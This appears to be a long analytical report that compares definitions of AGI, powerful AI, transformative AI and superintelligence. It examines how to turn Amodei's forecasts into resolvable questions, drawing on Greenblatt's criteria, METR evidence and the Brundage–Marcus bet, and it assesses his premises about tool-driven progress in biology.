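A definition can also leave out the comparison with human abilities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know which developments in AI could matter most. Dario Amodei was one of his three main technical advisers.

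Open Philanthropy later found that most people misunderstood the term, perhaps because it sounded like the "4th industrial revolution" that many others were predicting. Karnofsky had already admitted that his wording left a great deal to judgment, and had added a more detailed definition. An AI can meet it in any of these ways:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main cause of such a transition.
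- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and for about what people cost.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main cause of such a transition itself.

In a series of blog posts in 2021, Karnofsky described a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement (PASTA), his term for AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be one system or several working together. He argued that it could transform the world even if AI remained poor at other things.

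Amodei's alternative label, "Expert-Level Science and Engineering", is closer to PASTA than to his six properties. It leaves out writing and doesn't imply millions of copies, and an expert can be far less capable than a Nobel laureate.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". He allowed that a system might achieve this through speed, by combining many minds, or through better thinking. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) with large organizations of people instead of individuals. A country of geniuses that cooperated well could meet that standard even if none of its members could alone.

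| Definition | What it measures | Human standard | Do the number and speed of copies count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (2024) | Ability, and how much of it is available | A Nobel winner in most relevant fields; the best humans in remote work | Yes, both |
| Expert-Level Science and Engineering (2024) | Ability in two areas | An expert | No |
| AGI (2018 charter) | Coverage of economic tasks | "Humans", not specified further | Not stated |
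| AGI (2023 levels) | Ability | Skilled adults, from the median to the very best | No |
| AGI (2025 definition) | Ability | A well-educated adult | Speed at simple tasks is a tenth of the score; copies don't count |
| Transformative AI, rough (2016) | Effect on the world | None | Only through their effects |
| Transformative AI, detailed (2016) | Ability, coverage of jobs, or effect | Human scientists or ordinary workers | Cost counts in the test based on jobs |
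| PASTA (2021) | Ability to automate research | Everyone whose work advances science | Enough to speed up science |
| Superintelligence (2014) | Ability | Far beyond humans in nearly everything | They can help, but one copy may be enough |

### Four imagined systems

It is easier to see where these definitions disagree by applying them to particular systems:

- The slow laureate is a single copy of a model with a laureate's ability in most fields. It needs so much hardware that nobody can afford a second copy, and it works at a tenth of human speed.
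- The median worker does every remote job as well as the typical person who holds it, and runs as millions of cheap, fast copies.
- The laboratory scientist plans, runs and interprets experiments better than any laureate, also in millions of copies, but writes poor novels.
- The idle country has all six of Amodei's properties, but regulators don't let anyone use it.

| | Slow laureate | Median worker | Laboratory scientist | Idle country |
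|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | No | No | No, read literally | Yes |
| AGI (2018 charter) | Only if slowness doesn't matter | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Competent AGI or higher (2023 levels) | Yes | Yes | Depends on its other skills | Yes |
| AGI (2025 definition) | No | Probably | Depends on its other skills | Probably |
| Transformative AI, rough | Very unlikely | Possibly | Probably | No |
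| Transformative AI, detailed | Very unlikely | Probably not | Probably | Arguably |
| PASTA | No | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence (2014) | No | No | No | Probably |

If the slow laureate can also use a computer and work alone, it meets the definition that Anthropic sent to the White House in March 2025, which left out copies and speed. It fails Amodei's original definition, which includes both. DeepMind's levels don't include cost, so it could rank as Exceptional. It would lose points under the 2025 paper "A Definition of AGI", which scores how quickly an AI reads, writes and does arithmetic. Although it could do any intellectual task in research, adding one slow scientist to the millions already working would not noticeably speed up science.

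An AI equal to the median worker is almost exactly what Morris and colleagues mean by Competent AGI. It is doubtful that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, because half the people in any job are better at it. It probably also fails Karnofsky's test based on jobs. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. Both figures are below half, and the share of such jobs is smaller in poorer countries. The AI might still transform the economy by supplying millions of cheap office workers. Whether it could automate science depends on how much scientific progress comes from exceptional people and on who does the lab work.

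An AI laboratory scientist that writes bad novels might still count as smarter than a Nobel laureate in "most relevant fields", because writing is only one of the five fields Amodei names. But he gives writing extremely good novels as an example of what he means, and he requires top human skill in every kind of remote work. Bad novels would not matter under the 2025 definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues test whether an AI's writing is clear and well organized, not whether it is enjoyable to read. Bad novels would not stop the AI from curing diseases either, so Amodei's definition is stricter than his prediction about biology requires.

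A country of geniuses that sits idle still qualifies as powerful AI, because all six properties in Amodei's definition concern what the system can do. Morris and colleagues deliberately took the same approach, which they call "potential, not deployment", so that legal and social obstacles wouldn't affect a system's rating. They criticized OpenAI's charter for defining AGI through economic value, which seems to require that someone put the system to work. On Karnofsky's rough definition, the idle country is not transformative, since it has changed nothing. His detailed definition is harder to apply because the country could do everything scientists do but has had no chance to develop a technology that people could credit to it.

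Definitions based on money exclude a country of geniuses that is not put to work. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and METR lists world economic growth of 10% a year as another proposed threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the profit test because the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

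### Which definitions imply others

Powerful AI, as Amodei describes it, would also qualify as Competent, Expert and Exceptional AGI, since each of DeepMind's levels includes the ones below it. It would very probably qualify as PASTA too, because a population of tireless AIs that match Nobel laureates and can operate laboratory equipment could do nearly everything that research requires. But a system could qualify as AGI or PASTA without being powerful AI, as the examples of the median worker and the laboratory scientist show.

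Powerful AI does not strictly imply AGI as METR defines it, because METR requires projects that last months, while the longest tasks Amodei requires take weeks. It also doesn't imply AGI under the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Amodei's list doesn't mention memory, so an AI that completed a two-week task by rereading its own notes would meet his standard. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Under their definition, an AI that stored no long-term memories could score at most 90%, however well it did everything else. They still expect the two standards to coincide in practice, because they think relying on very long contexts fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated information.

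Transformative AI, on the rough definition, implies none of the other milestones. Cheap and nearly total surveillance could change civilization for centuries without any system as capable as a good secretary. Reaching any of those milestones also doesn't guarantee transformative AI, because effects depend on what people do with a technology. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that widespread surveillance was already possible with enough money, and that whether it permanently changed governments' power to suppress dissent depended more on politics than on technology.

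A superintelligent system would meet every level of AGI on DeepMind's scale except possibly the top one, since it could greatly exceed humans in general and still do worse than an occasional prodigy. But it wouldn't necessarily count as powerful AI, because that term also requires many copies, and a single superintelligent machine might fill an entire datacenter.

### Reading forecasts

If reaching one milestone guarantees that another has been reached, the second must be at least as likely as the first by any given date. Amodei's estimate of roughly even odds for powerful AI by 2028 or 2029 therefore implies at least roughly even odds for Competent AGI by then, but it doesn't imply anything about when the economy will be transformed.

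Karnofsky reasoned this way in 2016. He drew on a survey in which leading AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Their median answer gave this a 10% chance by 2024. Karnofsky considered transformative AI mostly the easier milestone, so he took the survey as modest support for his view that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He seriously doubted the survey, though, because he thought the researchers had answered without much thought.

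Karnofsky's 20-year period and the ten-year period in which Amodei gave a country of geniuses a 90% chance both end in 2036. But Karnofsky's 10% was a minimum, and his milestone was an effect on the world that could come about without any geniuses. The two figures therefore don't show that the odds of one event rose from 10% to 90%.

Two people can also agree completely about the technology but give very different dates for AGI. Suppose both expect AI to match the median remote worker in 2027, surpass laureates in 2029, and transform the economy by 2045. Asked when AGI will arrive, one may say 2027 and the other 2045. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that AGI was unlikely within a year. Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said AI had already surpassed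 AGI by some definitions, with coding as her clearest example. They were using different definitions and may not have disagreed about any particular model.

Requiring many copies can shift a date by years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, greater spending and more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. If the slow laureate appeared tomorrow and only one copy could be run, reaching a million copies would take six years at that rate. If hardware spending stayed constant and running costs fell about fourfold a year, it would take ten. This is an extreme case, because a company that has just trained a model can usually run far more than one copy. But it shows how Anthropic's shorter list and Amodei's original could produce dates a decade apart.

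Amodei distinguishes in his predictions between what AI can do and the effects it has. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected AI to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years because he thought it would take time to spread through society.

### The case for Amodei's definition, and against it

Amodei wanted to predict how fast biology would advance, so he needed to know how much research AI could do. That depends on how good the AI researchers are, how many there are and how fast they work. A definition based only on ability would not distinguish a single slow AI as capable as a Nobel laureate from a whole country of fast ones, even though the single AI would barely affect medicine and the country might transform it.

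Amodei also had good reason not to define powerful AI by its effects. Transformative AI is defined that way, so if he had started from it, his claim that powerful AI would change the world would have been true by definition. He described only what the system can do, so his prediction could turn out wrong. For example, if the "country of geniuses" sat idle, the period his prediction covers would begin, but no diseases would be cured.

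Amodei's choice of the name "powerful AI" is less successful. He wanted to avoid the science-fiction associations of "AGI", but Ball points out that hardly anyone outside the AI community has those associations. To almost everyone else, millions of machines smarter than Nobel Prize winners will sound like science fiction whatever their name.

The more serious complaint is that Amodei combines abilities that may arrive years apart. Morris and colleagues wrote before his essay, but they give reasons for keeping such things separate. They rate performance and generality on one scale and autonomy on another, because autonomy is partly a choice. A hospital might have an AI that could run a whole clinical trial and still decide to use it only as a consultant. Amodei's definition allows for this, since it requires only that the AI can work alone, not that anyone lets it. But he gives a single yes-or-no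 answer where Morris and colleagues would report several levels. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate a total score but recommend publishing an AI's results for each ability, because a high total can hide a crippling weakness.

Combining the abilities in one definition does more harm when the subject is danger, because several of the worst risks require only some of them. In his 2026 essay, Amodei calls powerful AI the level that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Hendrycks and colleagues list some kinds of AI that could come before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can carry out all of AI research without human input. An AI that could design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe even if it were slow, expensive and bad at writing fiction, so a government that waited for all six properties before acting would be too late.

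The combination is easier to defend in the case of biology, because Amodei is setting up a thought experiment and can choose any starting point he likes. But it is a poor way to track progress, because the answer to whether powerful AI existed was no in January 2026 and apparently still no in December, even though AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in between.

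## Turning the definition into questions a forecast could resolve

Amodei's definition has no resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. Several of its terms are too vague for a judge to apply. The criteria would have to specify a task and a particular laureate for testing "smarter", a list of fields and the number that counts as "most relevant fields", and readers whose verdict on "extremely good" novels both sides will accept.

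People already disagree about what Anthropic predicted. A commenter in *2025 in AI predictions* complains that the company's March 2025 wording sounds like a forecast of Nobel-level discoveries by early 2027. The commenter thinks Anthropic claimed only that AI would do what laureates can do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, which is a far easier standard.

### Choices for the question writer

A forecasting question can be about what AI is able to do or what people use it for. Amodei's definition is about ability, but use is easier to observe. Whoever writes the question must also decide whether a model counts if its developer withholds it from the general public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Amodei's forecasts are about whether the system exists, so unreleased models should count, but then the public may not learn the answer until months after the deadline.

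Average and best performance can differ widely. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considered large programming projects that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He guessed that by March 2026 models had even odds of completing such projects when they would take a person between a month and several years. He thought models would succeed nine times out of ten only on much shorter projects.

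Even with a numerical rule, the answer can depend on who applies it. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research when AI capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same policy and METR's assessment of the company that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

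The cause of a speedup is also hard to establish. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic attributing a jump in ability in spring 2026 to human research rather than AI. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

Surveys of staff raise a similar difficulty. When Anthropic released details of Mythos Preview, the company seemed to say that AI made its employees four times as productive. Greenblatt objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this could mean several things. AI might be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, or as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful because people get in each other's way. The claim could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without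 AI, including work that nobody would have bothered with otherwise. Greenblatt guessed that AI was as useful as having every employee work 1.55 times as fast.

Greenblatt takes the deadline of "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year, or the first six on a charitable reading.

### Greenblatt's three criteria

In November 2025 Greenblatt tried to turn Anthropic's forecast into one that could fail. In his post for Redwood Research, he inferred that powerful AI would be able to automate three kinds of work:

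- **AI research.** It could advance AI at least about as fast as human researchers do, with people stepping in only rarely, for example to choose between priorities.
- **Remote scientific research.** In most relevant fields, it could do virtually all the research that people at a given company or laboratory do remotely, once it had enough background information.
- **Remote white-collar work.** It could do the vast majority of these jobs. Enough copies could run to cover a substantial fraction of such work in America at once, perhaps more than a quarter.

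Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He expected the AI research criterion to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. He doesn't say how he would judge the prediction if AI could do AI research but not office work.

Greenblatt's criteria are based on whether anyone still needs human labor, rather than on a comparison with a Nobel laureate. That is easier to observe, but the criteria leave out writing novels and add a requirement that Amodei never stated. A company's research depends on many people who think differently, so a model might be able to do each of their jobs without being able to replace all of them together. Greenblatt noticed this problem and decided that Amodei must mean the whole company, because "country of geniuses" would otherwise be an odd phrase.

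Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%, and pointed out that even a good forecaster's predictions at those odds will often be wrong. He was doubtful mainly because of METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The trend implied that AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% reliability by the end of 2026, which is far from automating an engineer's job. He also thought that models would stay weak at a few necessary skills long after they had mastered most of the job, and that powerful AI might arrive one to four years after automated engineering.

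He considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend. He expected AI to speed up its own development by a large amount only once it could do much more of the work, and he estimated that companies make breakthroughs large enough to beat the trend about once a decade. He had more sympathy for the argument that models could barely do programming projects eighteen months earlier and were now decent at them, so another eighteen months might be enough. Partly because of this argument, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

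### The milestones for 2026

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027 for a verdict, so he worked out what should happen along the way if powerful AI arrived in March 2027. He started from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid progress in which a comparable system appears in September 2027. He judged that actual progress by October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months then had to fit into 17, so he shortened every interval to about 60% of its length. The result is his guess at what Anthropic should have expected, not a forecast the company made.

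To compare the milestones with what people reported, it helps to make two conversions. METR measures AI on its own set of tasks, while the milestones are about engineering tasks picked at random inside an AI company. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to allow for this. The other conversion connects how fast employees work with how fast AI improves. Greenblatt's April 2026 post on Mythos attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If AI makes employees work *L* times as fast and they have no extra computing power for experiments, his formula gives:

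*pace of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓*

By Greenblatt's formula, AI improves about 1.75 times as fast when employees work four times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's assessment that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast by November, and they use 1.2 for May in one calculation. Under the formula, those numbers mean employees worked about 3.7 times as fast in November and 1.6 times as fast in May.

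| Month in 2026 | Speed of research engineers in the timeline | Tasks AI completes more often than not in the timeline | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times | A day of an engineer's time | 1.75 times, Greenblatt's guess in April; tasks of about 6 hours, half of METR's 12 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| June | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | About 1.6 times for all technical staff in May; tasks too long for METR to measure reliably |
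| September | About 5 times | Many months | About 3.7 times for all technical staff by November |
| December | AI does virtually all research engineering | No limit given | In METR's autumn assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own |

AI roughly met the March milestone. It probably missed the June one, but the evidence is weak. A two-week task is 80 working hours, which corresponds to a METR horizon of 160 hours, and METR had begun to warn that its measurements were unreliable at a tenth of that length. By November, AI may have been only a few months behind the timeline in speeding up work. The December milestone looks out of reach, because an AI that had automated research engineering would not need people for the central parts of training.

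These comparisons are rough. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible in his formula, so the 3.7 could be anywhere from 2.8 to 11. The formula also covers all technical staff, though he thinks engineers gain more than their colleagues. Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

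The evidence is thinnest on task length. The September milestone also includes AI completing 90% of tasks that take a few weeks, which METR's published horizons can't test. Naam's comparison of METR's trend with research inside OpenAI and Google suggests that halving METR's figures is far too generous. Access to a company's records might not settle the matter either. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. The title of a November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI's research abilities as "getting harder to measure".

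### How Greenblatt changed his mind

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt (2025) gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029. He cut this to 15% after a year in which GPT-5 fell slightly below the trend, then raised it to about 26% in spring 2026. He gave 30% for a slightly easier milestone he calls parity, the point at which a company would lose less by firing all its human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. His median date for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030.

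Several models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI do programming projects that would take people months or years. In two of his own trials, on projects of 3 to 30 person-years, AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. He also said he had underestimated AI's time horizons on large, easily checked tasks. He had expected them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly over 100 times.

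His 2025 post had said that if progress in 2026 was faster than he expected but slower than the timeline, he would move his dates earlier and Anthropic should move its dates later. By June both had done roughly that, and Amodei's earliest date was now mid-2027.

The autumn evidence favors Anthropic more. In April Greenblatt wrote that he would move his median date for parity from five years away to about two and a half if AI really made Anthropic's staff four times as fast. METR's assessment implies they are 3.7 times as fast, which is close to that. Greenblatt published his spring probabilities before the assessment, so they and the original 6% may not reflect his view in December.

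### The Brundage–Marcus bet

On December 30, 2024, the AI skeptic Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage would break even on average if he had about a 91% chance of winning.

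The terms settle several choices a question writer has to make. The test is whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, with a suggested limit of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten separate systems don't count. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome. It has broad discretion and may take months.

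In the table, "open" means that the answer depends on trials that the judges would have to run or find.

| Task | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without inventing anything | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Open, though a whole novel fits easily in a model's context |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious fabrications | Open |
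| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Doubtful: Claude's compiler had 100,000 lines, but also bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction | Not shown: the best evidence is on passages of up to 450 words |
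| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Open |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Arguable, because of the 2026 proofs |
| Turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably close: Axiom Math converted a 7,500-page reference work |

Most of the open tasks test reliability. A model can write a hundred sound legal briefs and still fail if it invents a case in the next one, so impressive examples don't show that AI has passed. The mathematics task has an unusually exact rule, which the two men added after outside criticism. AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the papers may rely only on mathematics already in the formal libraries or close to what they contain.

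Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Failing on the books, the screenplays and the Nobel-caliber discoveries would be enough, so the verdict on discoveries may decide the outcome. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is the kind of achievement that wins the highest prizes, and people contributed little to the Unique Games proof. But the judges would have to count mathematics as science and decide whether a brilliant answer to an old question shifts a paradigm, and Marcus and Brundage did not define either term.

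The bet is easier to satisfy than Amodei's definition in some respects, since it has no requirements for copies, speed or laboratory equipment, and AI can fail two tasks. But its tasks include making Nobel-caliber discoveries, while a system could satisfy Amodei's wording without making one.

### Forecasts of similar milestones

On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025, based on 54 forecasters. Forecasters there also gave a 90% chance that AI would convert arbitrary proofs by 2030, and a 99% chance that it would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it. These numbers are nearly two years old, and Metaculus has since been wrong by years about the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, according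 to *2025 in AI predictions*.

The closest recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland and colleagues forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. This milestone is close to Amodei's requirement that the AI be more skilled than the best humans at remote work, but it doesn't specify how many copies can run. In November 2026, the team members put the probability of its arrival before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

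All of them also expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

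METR's assessment was the largest reason for the AI Futures Project's change of view. Less than three months earlier, even in the team's most aggressive model, the probability of AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied was under 4%. Since one document changed the forecasts this much, another could change them back. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A question writer has to decide how the question should resolve if there is a slowdown, because a company that postpones a model could make a forecast fail even if the forecaster judged the technology correctly.

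### A model question

The following question keeps one criterion for each of Amodei's six properties. The numbers are choices, and other writers could defend different ones.

*Will a single AI system, released or not, meet all six criteria before July 1, 2027? Before January 1, 2029?*

1. **Intelligence.** Specialists set ten new assignments in each of biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, and the writing assignments include complete novels. Winners of the field's highest prize, or people they name as equals, do the same assignments. Judges who don't know who did the work prefer the AI's in at least six out of ten, in at least four of the five fields.
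2. **Interfaces.** The AI gets the accounts and budget of a new remote employee and does 50 jobs that involve video calls, ordinary software, purchases and instructions to people. It beats the best of five leading professionals in more than half of them.
3. **Autonomy.** Ten organizations supply 40 real assignments that would each take an experienced employee two to four weeks. A quarter of them leave out something essential, so the AI has to ask. The organizations accept at least 80% of the results without major corrections.
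4. **Physical tools.** The AI plans ten experiments and runs them through the computer controls of a laboratory that its developer doesn't own. Technicians only load and unload the machines. Another laboratory reproduces at least eight of the results.
5. **Copies and speed.** An auditor confirms that the hardware used for training could run two million copies at once, with contexts as long as the other tests require. At that scale, each copy finishes typical remote tasks at least ten times as fast as a person.
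6. **Cooperation.** A thousand copies take on a project that would occupy a hundred people for a year. Experts judge the result at least as good as what a strong human team would produce.

The developer may train specialized versions for the cooperation test, since Amodei allows for that, but must otherwise use the same model throughout. A panel with no financial interest in the outcome has a year after each deadline to finish its tests, using only systems that existed by the deadline. If a developer refuses access to a system that might qualify, the panel announces that it can't decide, because a "no" could be false and would reward the developer for secrecy.

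Requiring four fields out of five is stricter than "most", since three would be a majority. But an AI could still pass with mediocre novels, although Amodei's example is extremely good ones. The interface test is also less demanding than his wording, because nobody can assemble the best person in the world at every remote job. The AI of December 2026 would probably pass the mathematics part but, judging by Epoch AI's office tasks, would fail the autonomy test.

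### The cost of requiring everything

Suppose a forecaster considers one of the six criteria certain to be met by the deadline and gives each of the other five a 70% chance. If the five are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they are always met or missed together, it is 70%. If all six have a 70% chance and are independent, the chance of meeting them all falls to about 12%.

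The truth is probably in between, because the same advances in AI would help with several criteria. For example, research might have a 60% chance of going well, with each of the five criteria having a 95% chance of being met if it does and a 32.5% chance if it doesn't. Each criterion would still have a 70% chance overall. If the criteria are independent within each case, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.6 × 0.95⁵ + 0.4 × 0.325⁵, or about 47%.

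A forecaster who gives powerful AI about even odds must therefore be much more confident in each of its five properties. If the properties were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 87% for all five together to have a 50% chance. They are only partly dependent, because better reasoning would help with both mathematics and office work, but the number of copies depends on chips, and laboratory work depends partly on what equipment a computer can control. The easiest mistake is to judge the most impressive property likely and give its probability to the whole definition.

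### Whether precise criteria miss the point

One objection is that a precise test measures something other than what Amodei meant. He was describing a collaborator that could transform biology, and an AI might pass 40 office assignments and ten experiments without being able to do that. Developers would also train their models to pass any test that mattered to investors.

Amodei's forecast about code gives the objection some support. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That November, Greenblatt judged that this had not come true, and Anthropic did not report a share above 90% for its own code until September 2026. The share is easy to check, but critics have pointed out that it is a poor measure of useful work.

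Greenblatt's timeline has the same weakness. Its milestone for October or November 2026 was AI that could usually rewrite the compiler for the programming language Rust from scratch, with similar performance. He chose this as a sign that automated engineering was near. By April he had found that AI was far better at such projects than at most engineering, because it could write tests and keep correcting its work until it passed them. An AI could meet the milestone and still lack the judgment a junior engineer needs.

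The AI Futures Project had a similar problem using time horizons to forecast when a company would rather give up its human programmers than give up AI for coding. It concluded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

Questions about what a company would rather do address more directly whether AI has become more valuable than people. But no company will fire its researchers to find out, so the answer depends on the opinion of insiders who may own shares in the company. Vague wording is worse, because it lets Anthropic's supporters and critics both claim in July 2027 that they were right.

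Marcus and Brundage compromised by writing down specific tasks and letting the judges interpret them. This works if both sides trust the judges, and it protects against an AI that passes on a technicality. A forecaster can go further by asking several imperfect questions at once, such as the six-part test, Greenblatt's criterion on AI research, and a vote of biologists on whether they would rather lose their best colleague or their AI. An AI trained to pass one would have trouble faking all three.

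## The argument that a few new tools produced most of modern biology

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The prediction depends on his view that biology has advanced mainly through a small number of new techniques, that a few unusually able people invented them, and that more such people would have invented more of them sooner. A country of geniuses would supply that talent. He argues this informally, partly from his own experience as a biologist, and calls the resulting number a guess.

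### Five premises and a conclusion

Amodei doesn't number his premises, but there are five:

1. Roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring living things or intervening in them, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
2. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than random search.
3. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier than they did.
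4. The successful projects were often small or afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity mattered more than money.
5. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so people can work on them at the same time.

He concludes that many more talented, creative researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more. Since he thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them, he expects the whole field to speed up by about the same factor.

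His examples are mostly techniques:

- CRISPR cuts DNA at a sequence the researcher chooses, and the cell's own repairs then disable or change the gene.
- Advanced microscopes use fluorescence, electrons or a fine probe to show structures that ordinary ones can't.
- Genome sequencing reads DNA and synthesis makes it to order, both at a small fraction of their former cost.
- Optogenetics gives neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that researchers can make them fire by shining a light on them.
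- mRNA vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognize.
- CAR-T therapy takes immune cells out of a patient, alters them to attack a cancer, and puts them back.
- The germ theory of disease, which is an idea rather than a tool, explained infections as the work of microbes. Amodei also lists the discovery that the immune system has a role in cancer.

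These examples cover about 150 years, so they can't establish a rate of one a year. Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at that rate or the figure of one half.

### How much progress came from tools

Alexander Krauss, who studies how science works at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has collected much of the relevant evidence. In *Discovery tools* (2026), he examined all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences, including economics, from 1901 to 2022. He classified 149 of them, or 28%, as new methods or tools. That is 1.2 a year across all of science, so one a year in biology alone is a generous estimate. But the prize recognizes few advances, and by 2022 no one had won it for optogenetics, CAR-T or mRNA vaccines.

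Tools also made many of the other discoveries possible. Krauss identifies ten tools that each led to at least four later Nobel-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope, X-ray diffraction and PCR, a method for copying a small sample of DNA millions of times. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), he traces more than 350 fields of science to new methods. About a quarter of those fields, such as laser physics, are about the method itself, so they trace to a new method by definition.

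Some of Krauss's findings are weaker than they sound. *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) reports that every Nobel-winning discovery relied on a sophisticated method or instrument, but it counts mathematics and statistics as methods. Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes therefore counts, and it is hard to think of a modern discovery that wouldn't.

There is also no agreed way to divide the credit. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the biology publisher Asimov Press, writes that forty years ago it took the pancreas glands of 24,000 pigs to make a pound of insulin. Engineered microbes now make the world's supply. Genetic engineering made that possible, but it helped diabetics only because researchers in the 1920s had discovered that insulin treats diabetes. Both discoveries were necessary, so crediting each with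 the full benefit would add up to 200%. A figure such as "more than half" depends on a rule for splitting the credit, which Amodei doesn't give.

McCarty also thinks modest improvements to ordinary methods matter a great deal. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, and he estimates that making a common technique even 10% faster could save them millions of hours a year. Such improvements rarely win prizes, so a study of Nobel discoveries will miss them.

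Methods have become a larger part of research. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a machine-learning classifier to sort more than 3 million papers. The share that mainly contributed a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Methods papers made up 30% to 50% of the total at every level of citation, from the top 1% to the bottom 1%. New methods are therefore common and most have little influence, which fits Amodei's view that a few matter enormously. But scientists doubled the share of their papers devoted to methods without any obvious surge in discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with his view.

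### Who invents the tools

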